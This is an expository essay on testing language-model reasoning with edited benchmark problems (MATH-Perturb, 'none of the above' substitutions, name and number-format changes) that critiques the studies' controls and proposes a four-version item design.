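A reasoning test can use a harmless edit as the baseline for a more demanding one. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did something close to this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public set of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways, both of which changed the correct answer. The simple edits, mostly new numbers, kept the solution method, while the hard edits changed a similar amount of text but made the old method fail.

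In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random to give presentations, and the solver has to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter has to sit between the other two. Three people in consecutive seats meet this condition with probability 1/3, so the answer is 1/36.

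| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Drop from simple to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 12.9 points |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 19.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 21.5 points |

The simple edits show that new text alone lowered these models' scores by at most about six points. The hard edits invalidated the old method and also made the problems harder, so either change could explain the rest of the drop. Huang and colleagues say that the hard versions need more advanced skills.

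To separate the causes, the researchers read the models' solutions to hard versions of problems that the models had solved in an easier form. In a sample of 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to reuse of the old method or assumptions. On the round-table problem, for example, Claude reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. If o1-mini's share held for all 56 of its errors on these problems, reuse would account for about 8 points of its 16.5-point drop. With only 20 errors sampled, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

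Errors in which the model gave the original problem's answer made up 15% of o1-mini's errors on the hard edits and under 10% for most models. These figures leave out cases where a model used the original method but got a different wrong answer, so they probably understate how often models reuse that method.

In their last check, Huang and colleagues showed each model the original problem and its solution before the edited problem. On the hard edits, o1-mini then solved 24 problems it had failed before and failed 24 it had solved. Some of these answers would have changed on a rerun even without the example, so the new failures can't all be attributed to the example misleading the model, as Huang and colleagues describe them. Claude, for instance, was right in half of 20 attempts at the round-table problem. An unrelated worked example is a better comparison. o1-mini scored 76.0% with an unrelated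 example and 78.5% with the original, which suggests that the original helped slightly more than it misled.

The missing control is a set of new problems that are as difficult as the hard edits but not adapted from familiar ones. If o1-mini also solved 78% of those, difficulty would explain its whole drop. If it solved 90%, the resemblance to a known problem would explain most of it.

### When "none of the other answers" is correct

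The medical study by Bedi and colleagues, which replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", has the same problem, because the edit removes a familiar answer and also changes the task. A clinician reviewed edited versions of 100 MedQA questions and accepted 68. The other 32 presumably still had a defensible answer among the remaining options. When a question asks for the best treatment, removing that treatment from the options can leave the next best as a reasonable choice. Only one clinician reviewed the questions, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

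Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a fault in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. A question asks for the name of an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. Removing "a fetus" from the options makes "an embryo", the stage just before, tempting. They used GPT-4o to screen out questions like this, and report that it agreed with people on 72.4% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.82. One of these figures must be wrong, because kappa can't be higher than raw agreement.

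Bedi and colleagues tested no people in the new format, but education researchers have, and people usually do worse.

| Study | People | Correct in the usual format | Correct with "none of the above" as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiBattista and colleagues, cited by Tam and colleagues | Students | 61% | 42% |
| Klapproth | 128 students, political knowledge | 75% | 49% |
| Jonsdottir and colleagues | 271 students, statistics | 89% | 86% |

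In *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, Klapproth (2025) randomly assigned students to the formats. The 49% is an average over 30 questions, and "none of the above" was correct on 20 of them. A third group, for whom that answer was mostly wrong, scored only 44%, so its presence alone seems to have lowered scores. In *The Effect of the Number of Distractors*, Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues (2021) found that the option lowered scores much less in a course where students practised with many such questions.

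To choose "none of the above", people have to reject every other option, and they also tend to avoid it. Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, describes an earlier experiment in which people avoided it even when they could have recalled the answer to an open-ended question.

People's accuracy fell by 3 to 26 points in the three studies. In the medical study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were within that range, with drops of 9 and 16 points, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B were above it, with drops of 34 to 38 points. But the questions were different, so a proper comparison would require people to answer the same 68 questions as the models.

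Models may also have learned to avoid "none of the above." Sánchez Salido and colleagues, whose method Bedi and colleagues used, acknowledge that exams often include this option but seldom make it the right answer. GPT-3.5 chose it in only 9% of their edited questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so lack of knowledge alone would not explain the low score. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests another explanation, that models pick the option that seems least wrong. Such a model would choose a poor answer over "none of the above" without having memorized anything.

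Tam and colleagues narrowed the possible explanations by also using "none of the above" as a wrong answer. Most of the 28 models then scored about as well as usual, so the phrase itself didn't confuse them. They lost 30% to 50% of their accuracy only when it was the correct answer. The loss was smaller in mathematics, where a solver can calculate the answer and then see that it isn't listed.

Training on the new format helped Llama-3-8B, but partly by making it choose "none of the above" more often. After the model trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong.

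The best evidence that memory plays a part comes from a comparison that keeps the format the same. Sánchez Salido and colleagues made the same replacement in public questions and in university entrance questions that had never been public. The models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on the public questions and 50% on the private ones. Differences in subject or difficulty might explain that gap, but the format can't. The loss was also nearly as large on the private questions, which the models could hardly have memorized.

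### Names, number formats and a look inside the model

Han and colleagues changed only names or number formats in 677 GSM8K problems. They had each model answer each version once and always choose the most likely next token, which makes the models look more consistent than they are. When two continuations are almost equally likely, any change in the text can change which one the model chooses.

Repeated sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, would reveal these near ties. If a model solves the unedited problem in 11 of 20 attempts and the edited one in 9, a flip from a right answer to a wrong one is weak evidence that the edit had an effect. If the count drops from 19 to 1, the edit clearly made a difference.

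Some of the flips are too common to be coin tosses. Han and colleagues counted only changes from right to wrong. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, and the edit does nothing except make it try again, the probability of such a flip is

p × (1 − p)

This can't exceed 25%, which it reaches when p is one half.

| Model | Flips after new names | Flips after new number formats |
|---|---|---|
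| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Unsteadiness could in principle account for the flips after new names in Llama and Qwen, but it would have to be severe. It can't account for the flips after new number formats, which must have another cause, though that cause might not be poor reasoning. For example, a model given "5 dollars" instead of "$5" might end its solution with "18 dollars", which a strict marking program might reject because it accepts only "18".

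Han and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models using the logit lens, a technique that shows which token a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer of processing. The predictions for the two versions diverged about two layers earlier in pairs that flipped than in pairs that didn't. In Mistral, for example, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average, compared with 11.6.

The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal state from its successful run on the original problem into its failed run on the edited one. If the answer becomes right, the copied part contains something that matters to the answer. Copying corrected 43 of 60 failures in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures have a specific location inside the model and the other models' failures don't. Repairs based on these findings fixed 12% of Llama's failures and 5% to 7% of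 the others'.

This is evidence of where the two runs differ, but not of which feature of the edit caused the difference. A harmless paraphrase would also make the predictions diverge, and the study has no paraphrases for comparison. When the edit preserves the answer, the successful run already contains information about the answer the failed run should give, so copying its state may just pass that answer on. A useful control would copy the state from a successful run on a third version, reworded in some other way. If that repaired the failed run equally well, the repair would depend little on names or number formats.

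### A design for one item

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model uses the direction of a gift. Changing "gives 5 to" to "gets 5 from" reverses the direction, but it also changes the verb, so a model could pass by adding whenever the problem contains "gets". The tester can separate verb from direction by writing four versions. Each begins "Ana has 12 apples" and ends "How many apples does Ana have now?" The last column gives the results of an imaginary model over many attempts.

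| Middle sentence | Correct answer | Answer if the model follows the verb | Share of attempts answering 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gives 5 apples to Ben. | 7 | 7 | 2% |
| Ben gives 5 apples to Ana. | 17 | 7 | 60% |
| Ana gets 5 apples from Ben. | 17 | 17 | 96% |
| Ben gets 5 apples from Ana. | 7 | 17 | 30% |

Each verb appears once with each answer, and so does each name at the start of the sentence. Neither predicts the answer on its own, so the model has to combine the two.

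A tester who used only the two sentences that begin with "Ana" would see the share answering 17 rise from 2% to 96% and conclude that the model understands direction almost perfectly. With all four, the effect of direction is the average for the two sentences in which Ana receives apples minus the average for the two in which she loses them:

(60 + 96)/2 − (2 + 30)/2 = 62 points

The effect of the verb is the average for "gets" minus the average for "gives":

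(96 + 30)/2 − (2 + 60)/2 = 32 points

The two effects add up to the 94 points that were attributed to direction alone in the simple test. A perfect solver would score 100 for direction and 0 for the verb.

The remaining controls deal with causes that the four versions share.

| Control | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same text | 20 attempts at each version | How much answers vary without an edit |
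| Reword two words, as the edit does | "Ana owns 12 apples. Ana hands 5 apples to Ben." | Whether any edit of this size changes the answer |
| Change something irrelevant | "Ben" becomes "Tom" | Whether the method finds effects where there should be none |
| Ask about the feature itself | "Who has more apples than before?" | Whether the model can read the direction, and whether the method detects it |
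| Give the sums alone | 12 − 5 and 12 + 5 | Whether the arithmetic is the difficulty |
| Ask people who haven't seen the key | All four versions | Whether the wording is clear |

If the imaginary model always named the right person but still answered 7 when Ben gave apples to Ana, it would have read the direction correctly but failed to use it. If it named the wrong person, the error would have been in reading the sentence.

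One story can't support a general claim, since the model may have trouble only with apples or with "gives". The tester should write the same four versions for many stories, with other verb pairs such as "lends" and "borrows" or "sells" and "buys". Smaller effects require more stories. If the targeted edit and the matched rewording lead to different outcomes on 20% of stories, it takes about 630 stories to detect a 5-point difference reliably. The tester should also report the effect of direction separately for each verb pair, because an effect that appears with "gives" and "gets" but not with "lends" and "borrows" comes from the particular words rather than the direction.
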